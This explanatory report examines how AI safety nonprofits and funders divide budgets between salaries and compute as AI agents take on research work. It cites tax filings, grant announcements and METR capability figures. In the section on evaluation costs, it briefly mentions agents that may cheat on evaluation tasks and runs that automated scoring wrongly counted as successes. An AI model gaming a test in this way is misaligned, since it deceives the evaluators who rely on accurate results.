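# People or Compute: How AI Safety Organizations Divide Their Budgets as AI Labor Gets Cheaper

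## What does a safety organization choose between when it sets its budget?

AI safety organizations study how advanced AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Most are research groups that depend on grants. They spend most of their money on salaries and some on compute, meaning computing power that they buy, rent or receive as a donation, either as hardware or as paid use of an AI model. For most of the field's history, compute was equipment, and a group bought roughly what its researchers needed. In 2025 and 2026, AI models became able to carry out long programming and research tasks. A director with $200,000 can now hire a researcher or spend the money on AI labor, and funders face the same choice on a larger scale.

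### The organizations and their funders

Research nonprofits employ their own staff and choose their own research questions. METR measures what AI models can do unaided, Redwood Research develops ways to use models safely even if they are untrustworthy, and Epoch AI publishes data on AI progress. Such groups often have several funders. FAR.AI, for example, secured commitments of more than $30 million in 2025, and *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists two foundations and a grantmaking fund among its main supporters.

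A university group is usually a professor with doctoral students and a few postdoctoral researchers. Some of its money comes from AI companies. In its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, lists teams at the University of Toronto and the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign among the recipients of a fund of more than $10 million.

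Government institutes do their own research and pay others to do more. Britain's AI Security Institute, or AISI, runs the Alignment Project, a £27 million fund that includes £5.6 million from OpenAI. Its first round drew more than 800 applications and supported 60 projects, with money for both people and compute.

The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that Coefficient Giving committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and training new people in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. Other funders are much smaller. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the investor Jaan Tallinn long financed alone, has a 2026 total of $64 million, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026).

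### GPUs, tokens and agents

A GPU is the type of chip used to train and run AI models. Training adjusts the numbers inside a model until its output improves. Fine-tuning is a shorter round of training that changes how a finished model behaves. Inference means running a trained model to get output. Safety groups need GPUs to alter a model or examine its internal workings, and they commonly rent them by the hour from cloud companies.

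A group that uses a model owned by a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI usually pays only for inference. The group's programs send text to the company's computers through an application programming interface (API), and the company charges by the token, which is about three quarters of an English word. API credits are a prepaid or donated allowance for this use.

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor. Software gives the model the task, runs each command it writes, adds the result to a running record, and feeds the whole record back for the next step. If every step adds 1,000 tokens, a 100-step task produces a record of 100,000 tokens, but the model processes about five million in total because it takes in the record again at each step. Companies charge less for text that a model has recently processed, so the cost rises more slowly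 than the number of tokens processed, but a day of agent work can still cost far more than a day of questions and answers.

### Three uses of a compute budget

A budget line called "compute" may cover three kinds of spending, which respond differently when the staff grows or shrinks.

Experiments on models are the most familiar use of compute. A researcher might fine-tune a model to conceal a flaw, test whether a detection method finds it, and then repeat the experiment with models of several sizes. Each repetition uses rented GPU hours. Other researchers need GPU hours for their own experiments, so this spending tends to rise with the number of researchers.

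Groups that evaluate models must also pay to run them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes an evaluation in which an agent attempts each of more than a hundred software tasks six times, for about 1,000 runs in all. The runs should take about a day, but the whole process typically lasts at least one to two weeks because the infrastructure breaks, some tasks need repair, and several people must check runs in which the agent may have cheated. A group can't replace the runs by hiring people, because it is studying the model's behavior, and hiring more evaluators usually leads to more runs.

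Money is sometimes not enough for this kind of work. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the organization examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report. Unreleased models have no list price, and the company has to agree to the study.

The newest use is AI labor, where the group pays for compute to run agents that do research, engineering or office work. An agent might write the code for an experiment, analyze the results, or reconcile the accounts. Of the three uses, only this one can directly replace a salary, because it buys work that an employee would otherwise do. Ajeya Cotra, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on technical AI safety in 2024, told the podcast 80,000 Hours that more than 80% of the funder's grant money went to salaries. She said that in a few years most of that money might buy API credits or GPU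 time for AIs that do a similar range of work.

One invoice can cover both AI that does staff work and compute for experiments. Suppose a researcher pays Anthropic for an agent that writes a test and then for running the test on the same model. The price per token may be the same, but only the spending on the agent saves staff time. A group that wants to compare people with compute therefore has to sort its spending by purpose, for instance with a separate API account for each. Cotra floated a similar idea for funders, who could keep separate accounts for the grant money that pays for grantees' AI use and see whether its share is rising as fast as it should.

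### A year in an invented ten-person nonprofit

A hypothetical nonprofit has a director, an operations manager and eight researchers. All the figures here are round numbers that illustrate how the budget lines relate, and they do not describe a typical group.

| Budget line | Illustrative amount | What could take its place |
|---|---:|---|
| Salaries, taxes and benefits | $2,000,000 | AI labor, for some tasks |
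| Office, equipment, travel, legal and accounting costs | $300,000 | Very little in the short run |
| Outside contractors | $100,000 | Staff time or AI labor, unless a study needs human participants |
| Rented GPUs for experiments | $300,000 | Fewer or smaller experiments |
| Use of the models under study | $120,000 | Fewer models or fewer runs |
| AI labor | $80,000 | Staff time or contractors |
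| Reserve | $100,000 | Any other line |
| Total | $3,000,000 | |

Compute comes to $500,000, a sixth of the budget, but only $80,000 of that pays for AI to do the work of staff. A funder who saw only the $500,000 figure might conclude that the group had already moved a long way toward AI labor, when it has hardly begun.

A researcher leaves at the end of March. An employee costs $200,000 a year on average, so the vacancy frees $150,000 over the remaining nine months. The director leaves the post empty instead of hiring a successor and moves the money to AI labor, bringing that budget to $230,000 for the year. Agents take over much of the coding and data analysis. The seven remaining researchers take over the rest of the work, which is choosing what the agents should try next and checking the results.

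The GPU bill does not fall when the researcher leaves, because agents that run experiments need GPUs too. The bill had averaged $37,500 for each of the eight researchers. If the agents launch experiments faster than a person would, it goes up, and the director may have to cap it. Hiring also raises the bill. A ninth researcher in January would have cost $200,000 in pay and benefits plus, at the same ratios, $37,500 for GPUs and $15,000 for the models under study.

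In July an AI company releases a new model, and the group wants to spend $40,000 evaluating it. The director takes the money from the GPU budget and postpones a training experiment. The evaluation and GPU budgets both pay for evidence about models, so the tradeoff is that the experiment's result arrives later. If the money had come from the AI labor budget, the researchers would have had to do more of their own coding during an urgent evaluation.

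In September another company donates $50,000 in API credits. The group can spend them only on that company's models, and they expire after six months. The credits can't pay salaries directly, but if the group was already going to buy that much from the company, they free up cash for any budget line. If the group had planned to use a competitor's model, the credits are worth less to it than $50,000.

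Then in November the main funder warns that next year's grant will arrive late. Payroll for nine people costs $150,000 a month, so the $100,000 reserve covers about 20 days. The director can shut down the agents and the rented GPUs within the month, but all three compute lines total less than $60,000 a month. Stopping every experiment, evaluation and agent would pay for about 12 more days of salaries.

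### Commitments, knowledge and restricted credits

Spending on people and spending on compute differ most in how long they commit an organization. A salary is in practice a commitment over years. Recruitment takes months, people move cities or turn down other jobs to accept a post, and dismissal brings notice periods and often severance pay. Coefficient Giving argues that organizations need a long time to expand, hire and plan, so money today is worth more to them than money in two years. Some of its large grants run for multiple years, including more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI.

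Most compute carries no such commitment. A group that pays by the token can stop at any time, and one that rents GPUs by the hour can stop when the job ends. Long GPU reservations cost less per hour but remove this flexibility, which matters most to a group whose income is uncertain or whose managers do not yet know how useful agents will be.

It also makes staff cuts harder to reverse than spending on AI labor. A group can try AI labor for a quarter and drop it at little cost. If it dismisses two researchers to pay for the trial and the trial fails, it may need most of a year to rebuild the team. Paying for the trial with money from an unfilled post, like the one in the invented nonprofit, is much safer.

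People also build up knowledge that an hourly comparison misses. METR measures the difficulty of its tasks by how long they take skilled contractors who have little background on each task. It therefore compares its results to the work of a new hire or freelancer, and warns that an agent able to do eight-hour tasks cannot necessarily do eight hours of an experienced professional's job. A researcher in the third year of a project knows which experiments failed and why, and which parts of the code are unreliable. That researcher also trains newcomers, some of whom later lead projects. An agent starts with whatever the group has written down. Groups can narrow this gap by keeping better records, but writing them takes staff time.

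Credits are the hardest part of the budget to spend on anything else. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that her funder already paid for ChatGPT subscriptions and API credits for a great many grantees. Credits are useful to a group that would have bought them anyway, but less useful to one with too few people to direct the agents. If the credits expire, the understaffed group may feel pressure to use them on work it would not otherwise have chosen.

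### Why the question became practical in 2025 and 2026

This would matter little if agents could do only short tasks. METR tracks their progress by their time horizon, the length of task (in hours of work by a human expert) that it predicts an agent will complete with a given probability. The time horizon describes how difficult the task is, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

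GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, reached about five hours. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months later, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's estimate for it as about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because METR had few tasks long enough to test such a model, but even its lower end is more than half a working day.

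A manager who delegates work needs it to succeed more than half the time. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR estimated the best public models of early 2026 could complete tasks about 12 hours long with 50% success, but only tasks about an hour and a half long with 80% success. On tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs that the automatic scoring had counted as successes. A group that delegates longer tasks therefore has to set aside more time for review.

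Everyday work is also messier than a test suite. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared an extrapolation of METR's trend with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own internal work. The extrapolation gave 26.7 hours at 80% success for September 2026, while the companies' figures were about 12 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google, or 133 and 177 times shorter. Some of that gap may come from the extrapolation, since METR regards its own measurements above 16 hours as unreliable, but the rest is hard to dismiss. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, also tried six models on real tasks from the staff of Epoch AI, a research nonprofit, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

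An agent can fall short of that standard and still save an employee many hours, which is enough to justify budgeting for it. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants each had eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster, using one of two randomly assigned models. Those with Claude Fable 5, the newer model, needed about 4.4 hours of their own work to match what the others achieved in eight with Opus 4.6, so the better model saved about three and a half hours of staff time. The pilot covered only one well-defined task with an easily measured result, and nobody worked without AI, so it cannot show how much time an agent saves compared with no agent.

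## How is the money split between people and compute, and is the split changing?

The best public figure for the traditional split comes from Cotra, who estimated that more than 80% of her funder's grant money went to salaries. She made the estimate in passing in her 80,000 Hours podcast interview, recorded in October 2025 and published in February 2026, and cited no financial accounts.

Cotra's estimate covers money that pays people to do research, policy analysis, advocacy and other work, and she did not limit it to AI grants. Policy groups need little compute, so including them makes the average salary share higher than it would be for only groups that run experiments on models. The estimate also describes one funder's grants, not the grantees' whole budgets. A group might spend its grant on salaries and get free compute from an AI company.

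Still, if salaries took more than 80% of the money, then rent, travel, events and compute together took less than 20%. We would need the accounts of groups that run many experiments to know whether the same was true of them.

### What organizations publish

Most American charities file a public annual tax return called Form 990. It has lines for salaries, rent, travel and information technology, but none for compute. But filers must name up to five of their highest-paid outside contractors that received more than $100,000, and these can include large compute suppliers. Redwood Research's 2024 return, republished by the website Siviq, names three: the cloud companies DigitalOcean and Lambda, and OpenAI. Redwood is the only group in the table below with separate figures for people and compute.

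METR's numbers come from its tax return, as summarized in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. The other rows come from what groups have told donors and the public. Epoch AI (2026) reviewed its finances for the previous year, and *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* describes that group's growth plans. Forethought, a nonprofit that studies how society should prepare for advanced AI, gives two budgets in its *2025 Fundraiser*. Transluce, which builds AI tools for examining other AI systems, posted a spending plan on Manifund. Apart runs short research contests and a fellowship, and a forum post, *Why is Apart Research suddenly in dire need of funding*, lists what it asked donors to cover.

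| Organization and period | Total | Staff | Compute | What the compute figure includes |
|---|---:|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research, spending in 2024 | $2.24 million | $842,000 (38%) | At least $623,000 (28%) | Cloud computing ($473,000) and use of OpenAI's models ($150,000), both for experiments |
| METR, spending in 2024 | $8.23 million | $4.08 million (50%), wages only | No figure in the summary | |
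| Epoch AI, spending in 2025 | $5 million | No figure; 21 full-time staff | No figure | |
| Apart Research, request for about 12 months | $954,800 | $691,200 (72%) | Not separated | Research software and lab infrastructure share a $156,000 line (16%) with conference travel |
| Forethought, two budgets for 2026 | $4.1 million or $5.1 million | A line of its own, for about 13 or 16 full-time equivalents | No such category | |
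| Transluce, one-year fundraising target | $11 million | Not separated | Not separated | A research line (60%) covers new engineers, an infrastructure team and ten times the compute |
| FAR.AI, commitments secured in 2025 | Over $30 million | No figure; 15 researchers, growing to more than 30 | No figure | |

Redwood's total in the table leaves out $679,955 in cash and building improvements that it transferred to Constellation, a Berkeley research center it used to run as a program. With the transfer included, staff account for 29% of spending and compute for 21%.

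Some grants are also hard to break down. Open Philanthropy listed its $1,557,000 for Timaeus, which studies how models change during training, only as operating expenses. Coefficient Giving has not divided its $160 million grant to Resolution, a new alignment research organization, into people and compute either. The split can be easier to find for AI companies. Epoch AI has separated spending on research compute, other compute and staff at Minimax and Z.ai, though it could not isolate staff costs at Anthropic.

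### People cost less than 80% at the groups that test models

Redwood was small, reporting six employees on its tax return for 2024. It paid the three compute suppliers $623,121, slightly more than the combined pay of its chief executive and chief scientist ($606,075). Compute was therefore a major cost for this kind of group before agents could do much research on their own. Redwood described all three contracts on the return as serving research experiments, so the 28% doesn't show that it had replaced staff with AI.

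Redwood's staff expense line leaves out some of the people it paid. One contractor received $105,000 for research management, and the expense line for outside services of this kind came to $337,323. If all of that went to people, their share of spending would rise from 38% to 53%, still well short of 80%.

Contractors matter even more at Palisade Research, which demonstrates dangerous behavior in AI systems. In one of its returns, also on Siviq, employees cost $331,625, or about 22% of spending. Two contractors, one for management and one for research, received a total of $341,200, more than the entire payroll. Palisade spent $151,695 on information technology for its programs, about a tenth of total spending, but that figure can include laptops as well as API bills.

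At METR, wages made up half of all spending, not counting payroll taxes and benefits. The other half covers rent, travel and outside contractors as well as compute. Apart's request, with 72% for staff, is the closest to Cotra's figure. Its contests and fellowships probably need fewer GPUs than Redwood's experiments. This is only weak evidence that the salary share depends mainly on the type of research, because there are so few groups to compare.

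### Why the accounts understate compute

Donated compute is the largest gap in reported spending. Filers of Form 990 leave donated services and the free use of equipment out of both income and spending, so a group that runs its experiments on free API credits reports less compute spending than a group that pays for the same work. When a funder pays a supplier directly for a grantee's subscriptions or credits, the cost also appears in the funder's books, not the grantee's.

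Other groups use hardware that someone else owns. A university may provide its researchers with a cluster, and governments also give out computing time. Sovereign AI, a British government body that invests in AI companies, has allocated more than three million GPU hours through the country's AI Research Resource. A safety group that received 1% of that would have about 30,000 GPU hours, worth about $60,000 at an assumed price of $2 an hour, and this compute would not appear in its spending figures.

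Groups can record compute spending under labels that don't mention compute. In 2024, Redwood reported only $7,932 in rent but $569,932 in "office expenses". That line and the $269,966 for information technology are the only ones that, together, are large enough to include most of the $623,121 Redwood paid to compute suppliers. The expense lines alone don't show this spending, which is identifiable only from the list of contractors.

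The contractor list is also incomplete because it starts at $100,000, so Redwood could have paid another AI company $99,000 without it appearing there. Subscriptions are even harder to find. Ten at $200 a month cost $24,000 a year, and a bookkeeper will probably record them as software. Staff often get AI help through subscriptions, so the accounts are least informative about AI labor.

Many young groups also lack accounts of their own, because a larger charity receives and reports their money. Epoch AI left a sponsor of this kind in early 2025, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, started out under one. METR's net assets at the end of 2024 exactly equal its surplus for that year, which suggests it had no separate finances before 2024.

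These gaps can distort a trend as well as a single year's figure. For example, a group might spend $2 million on staff and $300,000 on compute, and use another $300,000 of donated compute credits. Compute would be 13% of the combined total in its accounts, but 23% with the credits included. If the donor stopped giving and the group bought the same amount of compute itself, the recorded share would rise from 13% to 23% even though the research hadn't changed.

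### Start-ups that spend more on AI than on staff

Some companies have already shifted much further toward compute than any safety group in the table. 404 Media's *Startups Brag They Spend More Money on AI Than Human Employees* describes Swan AI, a four-person company that sells AI agents. Its chief executive, Amos Bar-Joseph, announced a $113,000 bill for one month of AI use and said he had never been prouder of an invoice. That is $28,250 per person. At that rate, a full year would be $339,000 per person, more than Redwood paid its chief scientist in 2024. Andrew Pignanelli of the General Intelligence Company said his firm spends more on tokens than on salaries on some days, and cited $4,000 spent on Claude Opus in one day.

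A start-up can find out fairly quickly whether such spending pays. Swan wants to reach $10 million in annual recurring revenue with fewer than ten people. Its founders can see from revenue whether its agents are bringing in customers, and any resulting sales help pay the next bill. A nonprofit that spent $113,000 on agents would get code, data and draft findings. Its grant would cover the bill whether or not the findings were right, and its researchers would have to spend time checking them.

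Swan's bill may also include costs that don't replace staff. Bar-Joseph said that part of it paid for work that sales, engineering, support and legal staff would otherwise do. Swan sells agents, so some of the rest may be the cost of serving its customers, which rises with sales. The nearest equivalent in a safety group's budget is the cost of running the models it studies.

The boasts also deserve some skepticism, because a company that sells AI agents is advertising its product when it talks about how heavily it relies on them. 404 Media points out that founders who brag about their AI bills leave open whether the money would have been better spent on employees, and that agents stuck in loops have wasted thousands of dollars. Chen Avnery, a co-founder of Fundable AI, defended the approach on the condition that AI spending yields ten times the output of the same money spent on people. His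 company can measure its output by counting the loan documents it processes, but a safety group would struggle to apply his test to most of its research.

### Is compute's share rising?

None of the groups in the table has published the same split for two different years, so any change has to be judged from indirect evidence, which can be misleading, as Redwood's history shows. According to ProPublica's *Redwood Research Group Inc*, wages fell from 40% of Redwood's spending in 2022 to 26% in 2023 and 25% in 2024. The wage share would have moved a great deal even if Redwood had never changed its view of compute, because the organization was also shrinking and separating from Constellation. In 2023 it paid out $5.1 million in grants, which lowered every other item's share of spending, and at least four members of its technical staff left. Total spending then fell by 77% in 2024.

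Transluce offers the clearest sign that compute's share is rising. It planned to expand its compute budget tenfold. It also planned to hire some engineers and build an infrastructure team, but that is unlikely to increase staff costs tenfold, so compute would probably take a larger share of the total. However, the plan depended on raising $11 million, and the post does not give the starting compute budget.

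The evidence on whether Epoch AI's split is changing is mixed. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists its larger donations since 2022, and the first one labeled as a compute budget is a $600,000 grant from Coefficient Giving in July 2026, equal to 12% of Epoch's 2025 spending. But in October the same funder added $22.7 million in general support, which can pay for staff or compute, and it reports that Epoch is roughly tripling its capacity. If annual spending also tripled, to $15 million, the $600,000 would be only 4% of the total.

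Other groups still describe growth mainly in terms of people. FAR.AI planned to double its research staff within a year. The larger of Forethought's two budgets adds $1 million and about three full-time equivalents, or roughly $320,000 each, including program costs and overhead. Higher pay can also raise the share of a budget spent on staff, even without new hires. Coefficient Giving has encouraged its grantees to consider both larger compute budgets and higher salaries to compete for talent.

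Compute spending can therefore rise many times over without increasing relative to salaries. Redwood's new two-year grant averages about $35 million a year, 12 times its total spending in 2024. If Redwood kept compute at 28% of its budget, it would spend nearly $10 million a year on compute, about 16 times what the three suppliers received in 2024.

The public evidence better supports growth in spending on both people and compute than a shift from one to the other. Compute's share has probably risen at some groups, and donated credits and subscriptions may hide part of the increase. But none of these accounts separates spending on AI labor from spending on experiments, so even a clear rise would not show that agents had taken over work from staff. Tax returns for 2026, the first full year in which AI labor could be a large cost, are not due until the middle of 2027.

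## What do funders advise and pay for?

Tax returns come out a year or more after the spending they describe, but funders' calls for proposals and grant announcements show sooner where budgets are heading. Coefficient Giving's matter most because of its size. Its AI safety commitments were $168 million in 2024 and should pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone, it committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025.

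### Coefficient Giving wants larger budgets for both

In early 2025, Open Philanthropy (since renamed) offered roughly $40 million over five months for work in 21 areas of technical safety research (*Request for Proposals*, 2025). Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million. Researchers could request small grants for expenses alone, such as API use, cloud computing or data from companies that pay people to produce it. Project grants could cover both salaries and these expenses for six months to two years. The funder also offered start-up money for academic labs, general support for existing institutes, and money to found new ones.

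Compute was the easiest of these to get. Open Philanthropy expected to decide some expense grants faster than usual, but to check proposals for new organizations more closely and hold them to a higher standard. A researcher who already had a salary could therefore get help sooner than a founder who wanted to hire.

The request treated compute as a cost of experiments. It described AI agents as still failing at many tasks that a human expert can finish in a day, so there was little reason to discuss paying for agents to do a grantee's work. A project's compute needs depended largely on its topic. Proposals for more transparent kinds of model, for instance, had to aim for at least the level of Pythia, a family of small open language models, which requires a substantial training budget. A theorist studying why models generalize well or badly might need hardly any compute.

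By 2026 Coefficient Giving was pressing its strongest grantees to ask for more money. In one update, it encourages higher salaries and larger compute budgets, the latter "to enable important technical research". It cites the rise of coding agents as one reason for urgency, but it doesn't suggest using agents in place of hires or advise grantees on how to divide additional money between staff and compute. It also expects to keep turning down good proposals and doesn't think every group should grow.

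Coefficient Giving's update gives no division between staff and compute for two of the year's large grants, to Redwood Research and Epoch AI. It reports more than $70 million over two years for Redwood. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) puts that grant at $36 million, about half as much, which may cover only one of the two years. Epoch's three-year grant of $68 million is more than double what the funder had given it in the previous four years. In October, Epoch listed general support equal to exactly a third of the grant, probably the first year's payment. Epoch plans to expand its benchmarking and data work and to add programs on the economics of AI. The benchmarking will need money to run models, and the economics programs will probably need mostly economists.

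### A shortage of people

Coefficient Giving no longer sees money as the main limit. It says that its own impact is limited mainly by staff time, and that the field has more promising projects than people to work on them. Its *Project Tailwind*, a call for people to start new safety organizations, describes top talent as the bottleneck to progress and offers a bounty for successful referrals of founders. EA Funds, which makes much smaller grants, argues that the field has plenty of courses and fellowships that develop people but too few organizations to employ them, because good founders are hard to find.

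The imbalance may get worse. Stan reports that Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. That projection depends on Anthropic and OpenAI going public. Only part of the money would go to AI safety, but even a small part would be large for a field this size.

A shortage of good researchers could justify either raising pay offers or buying more AI labor for the researchers a group already has. Higher pay helps the field most when it attracts people who would not otherwise work on safety at a nonprofit. Coefficient Giving has such people in mind when it says that many employees of leading AI companies could do more good by starting their own projects. If one safety group outbids another for a researcher, the field gains little unless the researcher does better work in the new job.

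Buying tokens doesn't take researchers away from other groups, which is an advantage of AI labor when every group is recruiting from the same small pool. But it doesn't help a group that has nobody to direct the agents.

Coefficient Giving's own shortage of staff also affects the kind of grants it makes. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. For example, it approved $10 million for an institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after their first conversation. Most of the grants above $20 million that it has ever made to reduce global catastrophic risks were made this year. Grantmakers who move this much money this quickly cannot examine every budget line by line. They probably leave the split between staff and compute to the groups they trust, which would help explain why the public guidance is so general.

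### Resolution's plan for people and tokens

The largest of these grants went to Resolution, a group founded in 2026 by researchers from Timaeus and from the alignment team at Britain's AI Security Institute. The group wants to develop theory and experiments that could justify confidence in an AI system before anyone builds it, and it expects to automate much of the work with AI labor.

Resolution describes the $160 million from Coefficient Giving as a base of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on "a combination of hiring success and compute needs". The base includes a small budget for grants to other groups. Resolution plans to spend its compute money on tokens, for reasoning that researchers and models do together, and on GPUs for small and medium-sized experiments. It rules out large training runs. This is one of the few grant announcements that separate spending on something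 close to AI labor, in this case tokens, from spending on compute for experiments.

The $52 million depends on hiring and compute needs, but Resolution has not published the formula, so outsiders can't tell whether both have to rise or whether strong compute needs can make up for slow hiring. A group that leaves posts empty because it finds agents good enough could lose money under the first rule but not the second. Either way, the funder keeps back about a third of the money until it can see how fast the group hires and how useful the tokens are.

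Resolution expects to have a large staff even as it uses AI labor. Its launch announcement set a target of 40 to 80 full-time equivalents after two years, and a job advertisement on the effective altruism movement's *Opportunities Board* describes it as growing to more than 60 staff in six months. The founders believe that most of the expected benefit will come from successful automation, "which means lots of tokens". But they also think today's models are worse than the best human researchers at choosing which theorems to prove and which experiments to run. They therefore plan to put a handful of research directors in charge of separate areas, each with wide control over hiring and research direction, and surround them with engineers and agents. They also expect that a large organization could more easily raise money and pay for the security that access to the best models may require.

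Resolution does not plan to hire early-career people who need substantial mentorship, which leaves its senior staff more time for agents and each other. The founders admit that this means fewer openings for newcomers to the field and more competition for the experienced researchers that other new groups need.

Resolution's pay is high for a nonprofit. Its advertisement for philosophers, *Research Scientist, Philosophy Program*, lists five salary levels, from $236,000 to $930,000. Strong researchers who can take a well-defined project from start to finish would typically join at one of the bottom two levels, the higher of which pays $346,000. OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment* lists $295,000 to $500,000 plus equity. Resolution has therefore largely closed the gap in base salary, but says it won't match the equity.

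### How much could be left for compute?

Resolution's announcement doesn't include a split between staff and compute or an end date for the grant. The staffing plan and advertised salaries are enough to illustrate a possible split, but only with assumptions that don't come from Resolution.

If the average salary is $346,000 and taxes, benefits, equipment and office costs add 30%, each person costs about $450,000 a year. If Resolution grows steadily from 10 people to 40 over two years, it employs 25 on average, or 50 person-years, at a cost of $22.5 million. If it also sets aside $10 million for grants to others, security and everything else that doesn't depend on the number of staff, the rest of its budget is available for compute.

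| Assumed growth | Person-years | Cost of staff | Left from the $108 million base | Left from the full $160 million |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 40 staff after two years | 50 | $22.5 million | $75.5 million | $127.5 million |
| 80 staff after two years | 90 | $40.5 million | $57.5 million | $109.5 million |
| 60 staff after six months, 80 after two years | 122.5 | $55.1 million | $42.9 million | $94.9 million |
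| The same, followed by a third year with 80 staff | 202.5 | $91.1 million | $6.9 million | $58.9 million |

Compute's possible share of the base runs from about 6% to 70%, mostly depending on how long the money has to last. With fast hiring, a third year uses up $36 million of the compute money, so the missing end date matters more than any of the salary figures. In that case, whether Resolution could afford much automation would depend on the $52 million.

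The amount left for compute also depends on salaries. If the average were $451,000, the middle of Resolution's five levels, the fast two-year plan would leave about $26 million of the base for compute instead of $43 million. An average below $346,000 would leave more than $43 million, which is quite possible because the *Opportunities Board* lists an operations job at $198,000.

The third row also suggests what "lots of tokens" might mean. It leaves about $350,000 of compute for each person-year, close to the $339,000 per person that the start-up Swan AI would spend in a year at its reported monthly rate, though Resolution's figure also has to cover GPUs. This would still be very unusual for a research nonprofit, since Redwood paid its three compute suppliers about $104,000 for each of its six employees in 2024.

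The founders' long-term plans lean further toward compute. They originally hoped to raise $100 million to $150 million, and to be ready to raise at least ten times as much if the early work succeeded. At $450,000 each, 80 people cost $36 million a year, so $1 billion would employ them for almost 28 years. A group that expects superintelligence within a few years would not raise that much for salaries unless it planned to become far larger. Resolution says it expects to need more "compute and/or humans", so the money could go to computing, a much larger staff, or both.

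Its founders are not confident that automation will work in time, and they warn that some mistakes in AI-assisted research will be very hard to catch. These risks are a good reason to hold back part of the grant, but the announced conditions concern hiring and compute needs, not whether the automated research is correct.

### How smaller funders handle compute

Most applicants will never negotiate a grant this large and are more likely to deal with programs that offer up to a few hundred thousand dollars. These programs differ in how much guidance they give on compute. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance* and Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes RFP* both set rules for budgets. The Long-Term Future Fund, which gave many researchers and groups their first grant, is shutting down. Its *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* explains that its managers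 decided to step back, and EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* describes its replacement. Manifund (2026) gives money to individuals, called regrantors, who choose the recipients. Grantees of the industry-backed AI Safety Fund, which the Frontier Model Forum now manages, include teams in Toronto and Illinois.

| Program | Size of grants | Published approach to compute |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | £50,000 to £1 million | Cash and donated credits; all costs must be reasonable and necessary |
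| Foresight Institute | $30,000 to $100,000 | Favors compute that automates work over large teams; itemized budget |
| Transformative AI Fund | Typically $10,000 to $150,000 | No rule on the fund's main page |
| Manifund regranting | From regrantors' starting pots of $50,000 to $200,000, as proposed for 2026 | Regrantors choose what to support |
| AI Safety Fund | Just over $450,000 on average in the latest round | No rule in the announcement of grants |

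Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports work on emerging technologies, comes closest to telling applicants to choose compute over people. One of its criteria is "AI-first work", which it describes as using resources and compute to automate workflows "instead of large team budgets". The size of the grants also favors compute, because $100,000 would pay for only half a year of the average employee in the invented nonprofit. Foresight also limits overhead to 10% of direct research costs, so a $100,000 grant can include at most about $9,100 of overhead. An API bill for a particular project is easy to present as a direct cost, while the salary of a manager who supports several projects is harder to fit into the grant.

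Foresight still judges applicants on their expertise and strongly favors those who will work regularly at one of its research sites. The criterion rewarding automation also appears in a call for local computing clusters, where applicants would build hardware that researchers and ordinary people can own. A team applying for that money would be technical and probably small anyway. The criterion is therefore evidence that one funder now rewards automation, but little evidence that the approach suits an established research group with eight staff.

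The Alignment Project tailors its funding to each project. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lists cash for salaries, operations or research expenses, and compute credits for training and experiments. Applicants first give a rough cost estimate, and those who reach the second stage submit a full budget. The program covers 100% of eligible costs. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that 101 shortlisted applicants worked with the institute's team to improve their plans and budgets before expert reviewers assessed them, which gave applicants a chance to correct requests for too few or too many GPUs.

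Credits let a funder with corporate partners offer more than its cash would buy. The cloud company Amazon Web Services is one of the Alignment Project's backers, and UK AISI says the project's cloud computing and API credits let grantees run experiments that academics usually can't afford. UK AISI also lets grantees discuss their ideas with an expert alignment researcher. That help may be worth more than extra credits to a mathematician or economist who is new to the field, and the grantee doesn't have to pay the researcher's salary.

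For the Transformative AI Fund, the size of the grant matters more than any rule. Its predecessor made more than 820 grants from 2017 on, totaling just under $35 million, or about $43,000 each. EA Funds says that a first grant of $25,000 can decide whether a pilot project happens. That sum pays for about six and a half weeks of work by an employee who costs $200,000 a year. It goes much further when spent on AI labor, provided that the founder can live on savings or other income for a while. Because small grants buy so little of anyone's time, they may shift toward compute sooner than large ones.

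Manifund's record so far favors people. In making the case for its program, it describes some of its best past grants, and where it says what the money bought, it was nearly always human work. Manifund paid $7,200 for five weeks of research on AI consciousness by Rob Long, who a year later founded the research group Eleos AI. Joseph Bloom received $25,000 for six months of independent research and later led work on model transparency at Britain's AI Security Institute. Another $190,000 paid consultants to write a benchmark of 3,600 questions about hazardous knowledge, at about $53 a question. Four Manifund regrantors gave Timaeus its first funding, $143,000, in August 2023.

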